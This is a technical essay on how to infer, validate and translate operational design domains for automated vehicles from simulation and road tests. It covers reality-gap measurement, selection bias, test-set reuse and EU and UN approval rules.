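Newer simulators produce more realistic camera images by learning from recordings. Researchers can check such a simulator by giving a driving model real and rendered images of the same scenes and comparing the outputs. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), rendering made a model's map of its surroundings less accurate, but its planning score fell only from 62.3 to 61.0. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), the positions planned for four seconds ahead differed by a median of 0.15 metres between real and rendered images, and the decision to go or stop was the same in 99.0% of frames.

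These averages come mostly from ordinary driving. Suppose 2% of the frames are close calls between going and stopping, and all the disagreements fall among them. Overall agreement of 99% would then mean only 50% agreement in the close calls, which determine where the boundary lies.

*DecoupleGS* (2026) used UniAD, a model that plans from camera images, to compare four neural simulators. The shortest time to a collision was 3.5 seconds with real images and between 2.4 and 3.3 seconds with rendered images, depending on the simulator. If the requirement were at least 3 seconds, UniAD's driving would pass with real images but fail in three of the four simulators.

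A world model generates the next images from earlier ones and the vehicle's actions, so besides rendering a recorded scene, it can show what would have happened if the vehicle had braked. In *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), a world model ranked six versions of a driving model in the same order as tests with real vehicles did. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.88 for hazardous lane changes and 0.84 for late braking. With only six versions, a correlation of 0.84 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.98. Ranking is also easier than locating a boundary, because a simulator can rank all six versions correctly while overstating each one's safe speed by 20 km/h.

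Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* that world models usually learn from recordings of human drivers, who rarely brake at full force or swerve. A vehicle near its performance boundary is more likely to do these things, so the world model must predict the results of actions that are rare in its training data. Realistic images don't guarantee that these predictions are accurate. Of the two driving world models they tested, the one with better image quality was worse at following the vehicle's actions.

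### Correcting the region with paired tests

A team can measure the simulator's error by running a sample of conditions both in simulation and in reality. For each pair it calculates the discrepancy

d(x) = F(x) − G(x)

where F(x) is the real result under condition x and G(x) the simulated one. Suppose the result is the smallest gap to the car in front, which must be at least 1.5 metres. In an equal number of dry and rainy pairs, the real gap is on average 0.2 metres smaller than the simulated gap on dry roads and 1 metre smaller in heavy rain.

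| Correction | Simulated gap required, dry | Simulated gap required, heavy rain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 m | 1.5 m |
| Average discrepancy of 0.6 m | 2.1 m | 2.1 m |
| Separate discrepancy for each condition | 1.7 m | 2.5 m |

The average correction shrinks the region too much on dry roads and too little in heavy rain. The separate corrections change its shape. With several continuous attributes, the team can fit a surrogate model to the discrepancies, as it would to the test results.

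If the real gap under some condition averages exactly 1.5 metres, about half of the runs still violate the requirement. If the gaps follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the average must be 0.82 metres higher to reduce violations to 5%, and 1.55 metres higher to reduce them to 0.1%. In heavy rain, the simulated gap must then be 3.3 metres for the 5% limit or about 4 metres for the 0.1% limit. The 4-metre figure depends on the tail of the distribution, which a few road tests cannot verify.

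Road tests must cover conditions on both sides of the simulated boundary, because tests inside the region can reveal conditions it wrongly includes but not those it wrongly excludes. Researchers rarely collect such evidence. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies and found that 107 compared sensor data or perception, but only 34 measured safety outcomes such as crashes. They call for sets of paired tests that report both kinds of disagreement and separate cases near the boundary from routine ones.

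Simulation can also help a team choose its road tests. In the small-car study by Stocco and colleagues, 25 of the 86 tests that succeeded in simulation failed on the physical track. The 42 tests in which the networks had been more uncertain in simulation included 21 of those 25 failures. Running only those 42 tests on the track would have saved about half the work but missed four failures.

### How many road tests simulation can replace

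Paired tests can also make an estimate of average performance more precise. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use a statistical method called control variates. The estimate is

F̄ − β(Ḡ₁ − Ḡ₂)

where F̄ is the average real result in the paired tests, Ḡ₁ the average simulated result in the same tests, Ḡ₂ the average over many additional simulations, and β a weight that the team calculates from the data. Suppose the average gap in the paired tests was 3.1 metres on the road and 3.5 metres in simulation, but only 3.3 metres in the additional simulations. The paired conditions were evidently a little easier than usual. With a weight of 0.9, the corrected estimate is 3.1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 2.92 metres. An error that adds the same amount to every simulated gap cancels out.

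With n paired tests and k additional simulations, the variance of the estimate is

(σ²/n) · (1 − ρ² · k/(k + n))

where σ² is the variance of the real results and ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. If simulation is unlimited, the second factor becomes 1 − ρ². For a correlation of 0.8 that is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, so 36 road tests do the work of 100. With only 1,000 additional simulations the team needs 39 road tests, and with 100 it needs 60.

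Luo and colleagues achieved a larger reduction in road testing. They compared recorded drives through intersections with neural reconstructions of the same scenes, measuring the distance to the nearest vehicle in each. The real and simulated distances had a correlation of 0.995, and 138 paired tests gave an estimate as precise as 807 road tests alone would have. For a walking robot, the correlation between simulated and real errors in speed was only 0.07, and simulation barely reduced the number of real tests needed.

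A correlation measured across a whole region overstates how much simulation reduces the number of road tests needed near the region's edge. Suppose simulated gaps vary across the region with a standard deviation of 2 metres, and each real gap differs from the simulated one by an unrelated error with a standard deviation of 1.5 metres. The correlation is 2/√(2² + 1.5²) = 0.8. Near the edge, the simulated gaps vary less, with a standard deviation of perhaps 0.5 metres, but the simulator's errors are as large as before. The correlation there falls to 0.5/√(0.5² + 1.5²) = 0.32, so the team needs 90 road tests instead of the 36 implied by a correlation of 0.8.

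The team may not know that the correlation has fallen, because it has few pairs from any one part of the boundary. With 20 pairs, a measured correlation of 0.8 is consistent with true values from about 0.55 to 0.92. The team could therefore need anywhere from 16 to 70 road tests in place of 100.

The problem is worse when conditions or failures are rare. If a vehicle fails one test in 1,000, then 1,000 pairs of simulated and real tests will contain one real failure on average, which is too few to tell whether the simulator reproduces failures. Because the method estimates averages, a team with a pointwise limit has to apply it separately in each cell, where it has fewer pairs.

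### Whether validation inside the region covers the edge

UN News reports that the global rules for automated driving systems require manufacturers to show that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* explains that manufacturers must also demonstrate the credibility of track and road tests. A May 2026 workshop on the use of virtual testing in vehicle regulation more generally listed uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels among the points that still needed agreement, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing*.

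Established engineering practice requires a simulator's developers to show that it is accurate enough for a declared use, not that it is as realistic as possible. When the use is inferring an operating domain, the simulator has to locate the boundary of reliable performance accurately. Good agreement with road results inside the region is weak evidence that it does, because a simulator in which the vehicle passed every test would also agree perfectly with the road wherever the vehicle never fails.

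The small-car experiments of Lambertenghi and colleagues show that agreement between simulation and reality on an easy course can be misleading. Both driving systems completed every run on that course in simulation and in reality, so a team validating the simulator there would have found no disagreement about success or failure. On the difficult course in the same room, the same simulator gave the wrong outcome for the camera network in every run and reproduced none of the other system's failures.

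Oefinger and colleagues propose that a world model's results should count as safety evidence only within a declared range of conditions, and only after its developers have measured how well simulated results predict real ones there. The model must also detect and reject conditions outside that range. By this standard, simulated results at the edge of an operating region count as evidence only if the validated range extends beyond that edge. The proposal is still hard to apply because no general method exists for defining such a range and reliably detecting departures from it.

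To validate the edge of the region, a team has to let the vehicle fail in reality, which it can do with dummies on a test track or with virtual obstacles in real sensor data. If the simulated limit is 60 km/h, for example, the team could run the same tests in simulation and in reality at speeds from 50 to 75 km/h. If the fastest real tests are too dangerous, it can end the domain at the highest speed its real tests support. After retraining the driving model, the team should run new paired tests, since the new version may respond differently to the simulator's errors.

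## When the system's own test results define the domain it is tested in

Even perfectly realistic tests leave a difficulty if a team uses them twice, once to draw the domain and again as evidence that the vehicle is safe inside it. The objection that this is circular has four steps:

1. A developer's safety case, the structured argument and evidence for a system's safety, claims that the system is acceptably safe in a specific operating environment.
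2. For an ADS, that environment is the ODD.
3. The team defines the ODD as the conditions in which the system passed its tests.
4. The claim therefore amounts to saying that the system passed its tests in the conditions in which it passed them.

A terrible vehicle could also be called "safe within its domain". If a car fails half of its tests whatever the conditions, and a team tests it once in each of 100 conditions, it will pass in about 50 of them, and those become its domain. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, lists 33 fallacies that can occur in safety cases. Its category of circular reasoning includes arguments that define a key term, here "domain", so that the claim becomes trivially true.

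This objection has three parts, each needing its own remedy: a logical problem, a statistical bias, and an incentive to game the result.

### Fixing the region makes the claim testable

A safety claim goes beyond past test results because it is about future driving. Once a team has written down a region and stopped changing it, new tests can show that the claim that the vehicle will fail on at most one trip in 1,000 there is false, regardless of how the team found the region.

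The claim becomes empty again if the team removes from the domain every condition in which the vehicle later fails. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, criticise a similar habit, fly-fix-fly, in which engineers operate a system, fix each problem that appears and carry on. They object that a failure never counts against the system if someone can say it was fixed or could not be reproduced. Excluding the condition in which a failure occurred also stops it from counting. A team can avoid this by stating before the new tests which results would make it withdraw the claim.

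The new tests must also resemble the driving that the claim covers. *A Finite-Sampling, Operational Domain Specific, and Provably Unbiased Connected and Automated Vehicle Safety Metric* (2021) notes that the domain in which a vehicle can operate safely depends on other road users and the test environment as well as the vehicle.

Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, defend measuring a model's actual domain for a different purpose. They argue that relying too heavily on a domain written by people gives false confidence, because a network processes arrays of numbers and can fail on inputs that people find easy. In their example, a detector labels street art on a building as a bus. They would use a human-written domain to design the model, then examine the trained model for gaps and use these to refine the domain, analyse hazards and build monitors.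 A list of places where a model fails is useful even if it proves nothing about the remaining places, so this approach isn't circular. Ryan and McDermid say they are unsure how feasible it is.

### Conditions that pass by luck

Suppose a team tests a vehicle 100 times in each of 100 conditions and includes in the operating domain only the conditions with no failures. Suppose also that the true failure rate is 1% in every condition. The chance of no failures in 100 tests is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the team includes about 37 conditions. The observed failure rate in those conditions is zero, but the vehicle will still fail 1% of the time in each of them.

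Pooling the results makes the mistake more convincing. The 37 conditions contain 3,700 tests without a failure, which would normally give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.08%, but the true rate is 12 times as high. The 63 rejected conditions have an observed failure rate of about 1.6%, although they are no worse than the others.

Selection works better when the true rate differs between conditions. If it is 0.1% in half of the conditions and 2% in the other half, the same rule admits about 45 of the good conditions and 7 of the bad ones. The average true rate, weighting each condition equally, falls from 1.05% to 0.34%. This is a large improvement, but the true rate is still above the observed rate of zero.

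Medical researchers face the same bias, known as the winner's curse, when they search a trial for the group of patients with the most extreme response. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) explains that the estimated effect for such a group is biased towards the extreme, and that an ordinary confidence interval contains the true effect less often than it should. According to *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026), selected winners often do worse in later experiments or real use than their first estimates suggest.

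An upper bound on each condition's failure rate does not by itself remove the bias, just as it does not for the leaves of a decision tree. With no failures in 100 tests, the usual 95% upper bound is 3.0%. If the true failure rate were 4% in each of 100 conditions, about two conditions would have no failures by luck, and the bound would be too low for both. It would be right for nearly all the others, but the vehicle would not drive in those conditions.

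A Bonferroni correction for 100 conditions raises the bound for a condition with no failures from 3.0% to 7.3%. To lower the corrected bound to 1%, the team would need about 760 tests without a failure in that condition.

Statisticians have developed less wasteful corrections. For example, *Co-Supervised Tree Synthesis for Interpretable Subgroup Identification and Honest Treatment Effect Inference* (2026) repeatedly resamples the trial data to find a lower bound on the largest treatment effect among a tree's leaves. Such methods may work poorly for domains built from conditions without failures, because resampling data that contain no failures never produces a failure.

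### Confirming the region with fresh tests

The simplest remedy is to draw the region with one set of tests and confirm it with another. If the system passes 300 new tests, drawn independently from the driving expected inside the region, the team can say with 95% confidence that its average failure rate there is below about 1%. In the first example, the system would fail an average of three out of 300 new tests in the 37 lucky conditions, and would have only a 5% chance of passing them all.

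A pointwise limit, which applies to each condition separately, requires many more tests. Testing each of the 37 conditions 300 times takes 11,100 tests, and if the true failure rate in every condition were just above 1%, about two conditions would still pass by luck. To keep the chance of admitting any condition with a failure rate above 1% below 5%, the team needs about 660 failure-free tests in each condition, or about 24,000 in total.

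Fresh tests also provide weaker evidence if the team keeps redrawing the region and retesting. Suppose it runs 300 tests, sees a failure, redraws the region and runs another 300. If the true failure rate stays at 1%, each attempt has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance of at least one pass in 14 attempts is about half. The team can plan for this by using half of the remaining error allowance on each attempt. It would then need about 370 failure-free tests on the first attempt, 440 on the second and 505 on the third. This works only if the team counts every attempt, including any it labels a trial run.

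The figure of 300 also assumes independent tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) instead models software whose chance of failing can depend on whether the previous run failed. If runs tend to succeed or fail together, the bound is higher, as it was for images of the same traffic sign.

For rare and severe failures, no developer can run enough confirmation tests before deployment. Human drivers in the United States had one fatality per 85 million miles in 2016. Koopman, Kane and Black calculate that a vehicle would need 255 million miles without a fatality to match that rate with 95% confidence, or 403 million miles if one occurred. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a cyclic dependency in which only deployment at scale can resolve the uncertainty about safety, but that uncertainty is too great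 to justify deployment with high confidence. It proposes basing the decision to deploy on a combination of validation, engineering rigour, feedback after deployment and safety culture.

A developer can also expand deployment gradually. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work by Bishop and colleagues on staged deployment, which limits early risk while safe operation provides evidence for the next stage. With an inferred domain, the first stage could cover only the conditions with the most confirmation tests.

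### Using the same tests for the next release

If developers change the software or the domain in response to the result from a confirmation set, that set can no longer provide an independent test of the next version. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, using randomly assigned labels that no classifier could predict more than 50% of the time on new data. From 10,000 random attributes, they selected 500 that happened to correlate with the label in both the training data and a separate holdout set of 10,000 cases. A classifier built from these attributes scored over 63% on the same holdout set.

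They also built a program that controls the analyst's access to the holdout set. If the training and holdout results are close, the program returns only the training result. Otherwise it returns the holdout result with random noise added, and it stops responding after a set number of such disagreements. The analyst therefore learns too little about individual holdout cases to exploit them. In the experiment with random labels, this prevented the false result.

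*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that limits how many model releases can be tested on the same test set. The program shows developers only whether each new model passed. After 32 releases, there are 2³² possible histories of passes and failures, and the test set must be large enough to give the right answer for all of them. Estimating accuracy to within one percentage point with 99.99% reliability takes about 46,000 labelled cases for one model. For 32 models, it takes 63,000 if the developers never see the results and 157,000 if they see whether each model passed. When the test set has been used for its planned number of releases, the program signals that a new one is needed, and the developers may use the old one for development.

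The same reasoning applies to the requirement of no failures at a 1% limit. One release needs 300 tests, whereas 32 releases need about 640 if the developers see no results and 2,500 if they see whether each release passed. But a team inferring a domain usually wants more than one answer per release. If it learned whether each release passed in each of 37 conditions, it would need about 82,000 tests by this simple argument.

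More efficient methods may need fewer, but detailed feedback makes reusing a test set riskier. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies how large a test set must be to track the best model's score in the worst case. With a fixed number of criteria, the required size grows only with the logarithm of the number of models submitted. Once the number of criteria is proportional to that logarithm, the required size grows with the square root of the number of models, so 100 times as many submissions require ten times as many test cases.

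Allouah and Duchi also attacked four benchmarks for language models. They submitted many random ways of dividing the questions between two existing models, then used the feedback to merge these divisions into one combined model. With feedback on each task, the combined model ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 95% of trials. With feedback only on the overall score, this happened in 49%. The attacks were deliberate, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem.

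Ordinary reuse of a test set often seems to do little harm. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) uses 36,000 trained models to compare choosing a model's settings on the test set with choosing them on separate data. On a standard set of small photographs, both methods gave the same test accuracy in 48% of runs, nearly always because they had picked the same settings. In 20 of 24 comparisons on three benchmarks, tuning on the test set inflated results by less, on average, than the normal variation between runs, and the ranking of models barely changed.

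These results are less reassuring for an operating domain. Each run compared only 30 groups of settings, while a team defining a domain may choose among thousands of cells. A ranking can also stay correct when every score is too high, but a domain depends on whether the failure rate itself is below the limit.

Whether the same test results can both define the domain and evaluate the system within it is a separate question from whether tests of an old release still count. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires the tests behind a reliability claim to use the same software version. Koopman, Kane and Black similarly argue that field testing alone can rule out new faults only if testing starts over after every fix, although engineering analysis may reduce the retesting needed.

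*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives partial credit for old tests when the vehicle stays the same but the conditions change. In its example, an assessor is 90% confident that summer driving is no riskier than winter driving, and 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace about 120 summer ones. The calculation assumes no failures under the old conditions. A team that has narrowed its domain probably did so because there were failures, in which case it can't use this calculation to claim credit for its old tests, even though the narrower domain should be no riskier.

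### Shrinking the domain until it passes

A developer can report test statistics honestly and still choose a domain that is too easy. A car that drives only around an empty car park at noon may pass every new test but have little practical use.

The developer can also keep almost all of the domain and cut out the failures one by one. Suppose a vehicle fails 50 of 10,000 tests for reasons unrelated to the recorded conditions. With enough attributes, the developer can enclose each failure in a tiny cell, such as 43 to 44 km/h in light rain on a curve with two parked vans. If each cell contains 0.01% of driving, the exclusions remove 0.5% of driving from the domain and reduce the observed failure rate from 0.5% to zero. The true rate hardly changes, and 1,000 new tests in the remaining domain would still produce about five failures.

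A developer can also choose coarse attributes, so that failures in low sun barely affect the average for "daylight". New random tests may not reveal those failures, because each set contains the same small share of low-sun cases.

One safeguard is to declare a minimum useful domain before testing. A shuttle operator might require the vehicle to cover the route between an airport and a station from 6 a.m. to midnight, and to complete 90% of scheduled trips over a year. If the inferred domain allows only 40% of scheduled trips, the project has failed, even if the vehicle completes all of the allowed trips without error. The requirement gives the developer a reason to improve the model's performance in rain, for example, instead of excluding rain from the domain.

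The team should also fix the failure limit in advance. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) derives such a limit from a safety objective for an aircraft system that warns pilots about no-entry signs. The objective allows the system to miss a sign on at most 2 in 10,000 taxi operations. The system examines 12 images and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six. If misses were independent, the objective would allow the network to miss the sign in up to 12.4% of images, and Pai sets the requirement at 10%. Setting the limit first prevents a developer from measuring a miss rate of 15% and then declaring it acceptable.

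Pai acknowledges that misses in consecutive images are not independent and says that engineers must therefore verify the finished system without assuming independence. He also attributes model failures on disturbed or abnormal inputs to an inadequate definition of the ODD. He recommends including such inputs in the ODD so that they count in the evaluation.

Someone other than the developer should choose the confirmation tests. Renggli and colleagues distinguish the team that supplies the test set from the team that builds the model, though they accept that the same people may do both jobs. An independent tester could vary conditions that the developer did not record, for example by driving towards a low sun. Koopman, Kane and Black warn that a system that passes a familiar set of tests is free only of the faults those tests can find.

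The developer can also publish the conditions it excluded. Reviewing a safety case for a Swiss radioactive waste repository, Greenwell and colleagues recommended listing some of the scenarios that the experts had suggested but not considered, with the reasons. For a vehicle, each entry could give the excluded condition, the number of tests and failures, the share of the intended driving that the condition accounts for, and the suspected cause of the failures. If a developer had tried 100 conditions and rejected 63, most of them after one or two failures, a reader would suspect that much of the domain's boundary was due to chance.

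### How different specifying first really is

Teams that write the ODD first also change it after bad results, which means they too select conditions by their results. Hawkins, in *Defining the operating environment*, advises developers to define the domain explicitly and demonstrate safety inside it, but adds that they may need to restrict it further if they can't demonstrate enough safety. He also suggests using operational experience to refine the description.

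Specifying the domain first and inferring it from test results differ statistically only in degree. In the example with 100 equally risky conditions, the tests produce about 100 failures in 10,000 runs. A specify-first team might exclude only the worst condition, with perhaps four failures. Its observed failure rate would fall from 1% to 0.97%, still close to the true rate. A team that keeps only the conditions without failures reports a rate of zero. A specify-first team that excludes dozens of conditions because of their failures has nearly the same bias and needs fresh tests just as much.

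*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* treats the ODD as the boundaries within which the system is required to work, and expects tests to cover the essential scenarios in the original design. A failure inside those boundaries breaks a requirement, so someone has to repair the system or openly reduce what it is claimed to do. When a team infers the domain from test results, the same failure only helps to locate the domain's edge. Declaring a minimum domain in advance restores the requirement, at least for the conditions that domain includes.

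Koopman (2025), in *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, asks whether the usual definition of a safety case is broken, because it refers to "a given operating environment" although real environments change and nobody defines them completely. This is a problem for both procedures, since experts who specify the domain first can overlook a condition as easily as test data can omit one.

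Experts, however, can explain a boundary without relying on the test results. Hawkins gives the example of cameras that work poorly in bright sunlight at oblique angles. An engineer who excludes low sun for this reason can predict which other angles and cameras will cause trouble, then check the prediction. A team that infers its domain can likewise look for a cause of each exclusion it finds and test predictions based on it. If it can find no cause, it should test the condition again before deciding whether the failures were due to chance.

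## Turning a learned region into a domain a regulator can approve

A team that has confirmed a region with fresh tests may still not be able to submit it for approval. An approved ODD is a list of conditions that people can read, but a Gaussian process stores its region as test results and a formula for interpolating between them, and the boundary may curve through 20 attributes at once. Shakeri notes that an ODD can contain infinitely many combinations of values, while its specification is a finite set of statements about attributes. The team has to translate the region into such statements, which nearly always changes the region.

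### Naming the conditions

The team first matches the learned region's attributes to a vocabulary that the regulator also uses. ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) sets requirements for arranging operating conditions in a hierarchy and for writing an ODD with them. In April 2025, the standards body ASAM (2025) released OpenODD, a machine-readable format in which engineers write rules that include or exclude conditions. They can convert these rules from a text file to a spreadsheet. An authority could use the format to check whether a vehicle may drive in its area, according to the University of Warwick's *Autonomous vehicle safety standard concept enables tests needed to be road ready*.

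A named condition is of little use if the vehicle can't measure it, and ASAM lists "measurable and verifiable" among the requirements for its format. In *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, Torens, Gupta and colleagues give the example of a cobblestone road, which is easy to specify but may be hard for a sensor to distinguish from concrete. They also describe a type of statement that defines a named condition by measurements, such as "light rain" by droplet size and rain rate.

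Named conditions can also be too coarse. Suppose the learned limit on a vehicle's speed is 100 km/h minus 2 km/h for each mm/h of rain, and the region ends at 40 mm/h of rain. The vocabulary has three levels of rain: light (up to 2.5 mm/h), moderate (up to 7.6) and heavy (up to 50). The team can admit light rain at up to 95 km/h and moderate rain at up to about 85 km/h. It can't admit heavy rain at any speed, because that level extends beyond 40 mm/h. On a plot of speed against rain, the resulting domain covers only 28% of the region's area. The team should use numbers wherever the format permits.

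### Fitting rules inside the boundary

With one limit R on rain and one limit on speed, the speed limit has to be safe in the heaviest rain allowed, so it is 100 − 2R. The domain is a rectangle with an area of R × (100 − 2R). This is largest at R = 25, where the area is 25 × 50 = 1,250, or 52% of the whole region's 2,400.

A second rule allows a higher speed in lighter rain. The table gives the best rule set of each size. Each speed limit applies to rain above the previous rate and up to the stated one.

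| Rules | Limits | Share of the region kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 km/h up to 25 mm/h | 52% |
| 2 | 67 km/h up to 16.7 mm/h; 33 km/h up to 33.3 mm/h | 69% |
| 4 | 80, 60, 40 and 20 km/h, in steps of 10 mm/h | 83% |
| 8 | From 90 down to 20 km/h, in steps of 5 mm/h | 92% |
| 16 | From 95 down to 20 km/h, in steps of 2.5 mm/h | 96% |

Once there are four rules, each doubling of their number halves the loss. A list of sixteen speed limits for rain might still be readable, but it grows to 320 entries if the limits also vary across four levels of light and five types of road.

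In this example, the team could avoid the loss by writing down the formula itself. Shakeri's statements cannot express it, because each compares one attribute with a fixed value, but a format that permitted arithmetic could. However, the boundary of a Gaussian process fitted to hundreds of tests has no short formula.

Setting an independent range for each attribute excludes much more of the reliable region when many attributes interact. Suppose each attribute's difficulty runs from 0 to 1, and the vehicle is reliable as long as the difficulties add up to no more than 1. The best single set of ranges allows each of d attributes a difficulty of up to 1/d and keeps d!/dᵈ of the region. That is 50% for two attributes, 22% for three and less than 4% for five.

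Engineers can avoid this loss by ignoring the interactions, but they then risk including conditions where the model is unreliable. Torens and colleagues tested a drone that uses a camera to detect people on a landing pad. Its ODD consists of heights from 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second, and limits of 10 degrees on pitch and roll, which match the conditions in the training data. These ranges allow the drone to fly at top speed at the lowest height, where the ground crosses the image 2.5 times as fast as at 50 metres. Engineers cannot tell from the ranges alone whether the detector works in that combination.

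### Rounding, averages and what to report

Rounding can also create false inclusions. A team with the two rules in the table might prefer round numbers, such as 70 km/h in rain up to 20 mm/h and 35 km/h in rain up to 35 mm/h. These rules keep more of the region (79%), but they allow 70 km/h at 20 mm/h, where the vehicle is reliable only up to 60 km/h. False inclusions make up only 1.6% of the new domain's area, but a vehicle driving at the 70 km/h limit will be outside the region whenever the rain is between 15 and 20 mm/h. Rounding inward, to 70 km/h up to 15 mm/h and 30 km/h up to 35 mm/h, creates no false inclusions and still keeps 69% of the region.

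Area is also a poor measure of usefulness, because it counts every combination equally. The best single rule by area limits the vehicle to 50 km/h even on dry roads. If 95% of driving is in rain of 5 mm/h or less, a motorway operator would prefer a single rule of 90 km/h up to 5 mm/h. That rule keeps only 19% of the region's area but permits nearly full speed during most driving hours. A team should therefore report the share of expected driving that the translation keeps as well as the share of the region. It should also report how far any false inclusions extend beyond the boundary.

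For a region with more attributes, a program can build the rules one at a time. It starts with a small box of conditions inside the region and widens each range while the whole box stays inside. It then looks for another box that covers as much of the remaining region as possible. If performance always gets worse as each attribute increases, the program needs to check only the corner of each box where every attribute is highest. But one simulated driving system passed a row of obstacles reliably only at their deepest position. When performance doesn't steadily worsen, a box can have reliable corners and an unreliable middle, so the team must also test the interior.

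A decision tree fitted to the region's predictions also produces readable rules, but they include some conditions outside the region. The tree minimises wrong classifications, so it accepts some false inclusions to avoid a larger number of false exclusions. For rain up to 16.7 mm/h, it would set the speed limit near 83 km/h, halfway between the true limits at the two ends of the range. That is 16 km/h too fast at 16.7 mm/h. The team can let the tree choose the cells, then lower each cell's speed limit until its worst corner is inside the region. The clusters of a fuzzy behaviour oracle would need similar treatment because they have no sharp edges.

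A guarantee for the learned region may not carry over to the translated domain. A limit on failure probability that holds at every point of the region also holds in any part of it, but a limit on the average may not, because the average rises if the rules exclude mostly easy driving. The team should therefore run its confirmation tests in the translated domain.

### Conditions without a readable name

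Some learned regions depend on attributes that no operating-domain vocabulary contains. A monitor that uses a network's internal features may predict failures well, but its boundary could be a condition such as "feature 214 below 0.37". An operator can't plan a trip around that condition, and an inspector can't arrange a test at that threshold. Retraining the network may also change what feature 214 responds to.

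The team can look for human-readable conditions that accompany high values of the feature. Suppose the feature exceeds its limit in 90% of cases with low sun on a wet road and in 1% of all other cases. The team can exclude low sun on wet roads from the ODD and have the vehicle check the feature in all other conditions. The readable conditions then set the ODD's outer limits, and the check rejects about 1% of cases inside them. The regulator needs to know that rate because a vehicle usually has to stop when the check rejects a case in traffic, and stopping carries its own risk.

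A manufacturer might instead ask the regulator to approve the procedure that produces the domain, including data collection, estimation and confirmation tests. Some governments are considering a similar approach to AI in vehicles generally. According to summaries of UN papers on GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands proposed in October 2026 that manufacturers operate an AI management system. The system would cover data, model development, validation and changes, and would make test procedures for individual AI products unnecessary. That month, Japan raised concerns about systems in which a single AI model performs the whole driving task. Their decisions are hard to inspect and reproduce, and investigators may be unable to find the cause of an accident.

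Current EU law allows manufacturers to use the procedure as evidence but not to replace a description of the ODD. The European Commission's 2022 regulation requires them to state the limits of the ODD, list all input and sensed variables with their working ranges, and explain how each variable affects the system's behaviour. Manufacturers can keep detailed safety analyses confidential but must let inspectors examine them. A team could therefore put readable rules in its application and present the learned region as part of the supporting analysis.

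The description is worth keeping even if a regulator trusts the procedure, because it lets independent testers check the manufacturer's claim. If a manufacturer claims that its vehicle is reliable at 70 km/h in rain up to 15 mm/h, a tester can look for a failure under those conditions. If only the manufacturer's software can determine whether a condition is inside the domain, the tester can't tell whether a failure contradicts the claim.

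### Who declares the domain, and with what evidence

Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer establishes the conditions and boundaries of the ODD. The vehicle must recognise conditions including rain and snow, time of day, light, fog, lane markings and road category. These provisions do not specify whether the manufacturer must choose the boundaries before or after testing, so an inferred domain appears to be eligible. But the manufacturer must derive its test scenarios from the ODD, so a team that infers the domain needs scenarios derived from the final version.

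The manufacturer declares that the system is free of unreasonable risk and supports this with validation results, including their uncertainty. The definition of unreasonable risk leaves open whether it means an average over all driving, but the assessment rules require evidence that the system does not increase risk compared with manual driving, either overall or in any safety-relevant scenario. So a manufacturer can't use easy motorway driving to compensate for a dangerous scenario, although the risk within each scenario can still be an average.

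The regulation gives an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation. Showing with 95% confidence that a vehicle meets this limit from driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a death, so manufacturers have to rely largely on other evidence. The authority checks the manufacturer's argument, tests the vehicle on a track and on real roads, and examines critical scenarios such as reaching the edge of the ODD.

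Some performance requirements apply regardless of how the manufacturer defines the domain. For example, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h on urban or rural roads must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h. A team that inferred its domain using a more lenient requirement would have to estimate the region again.

The EU regulation covers vehicles in predefined areas, vehicles on fixed routes, and automated parking. A separate scheme for small series limits fully automated vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type each year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds technical requirements for automated parking as a step towards lifting that limit for vehicles with automated parking. For parking, the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria, so the manufacturer can't choose a failure limit to suit its results.

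UN Regulation No. 185, on automated driving systems, requires driving performance at least as good as a competent human driver's. It is not yet in force. A treaty notice issued on 30 July (United Nations, 2026) gives the parties six months to object, and the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News had expected it to take effect about a month after the June 2026 vote.

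Japan's representative told a UN meeting in March that the new rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The remark is in meeting notes accompanying the *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the negotiations. UNECE's *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a parallel set of rules for countries under a different treaty, similarly calls for virtual, track and real-world testing and a safety case from the manufacturer. This approach suits an inferred domain because the manufacturer can explain in the safety case how it found the boundary, but it also leaves more to the judgement of individual authorities.

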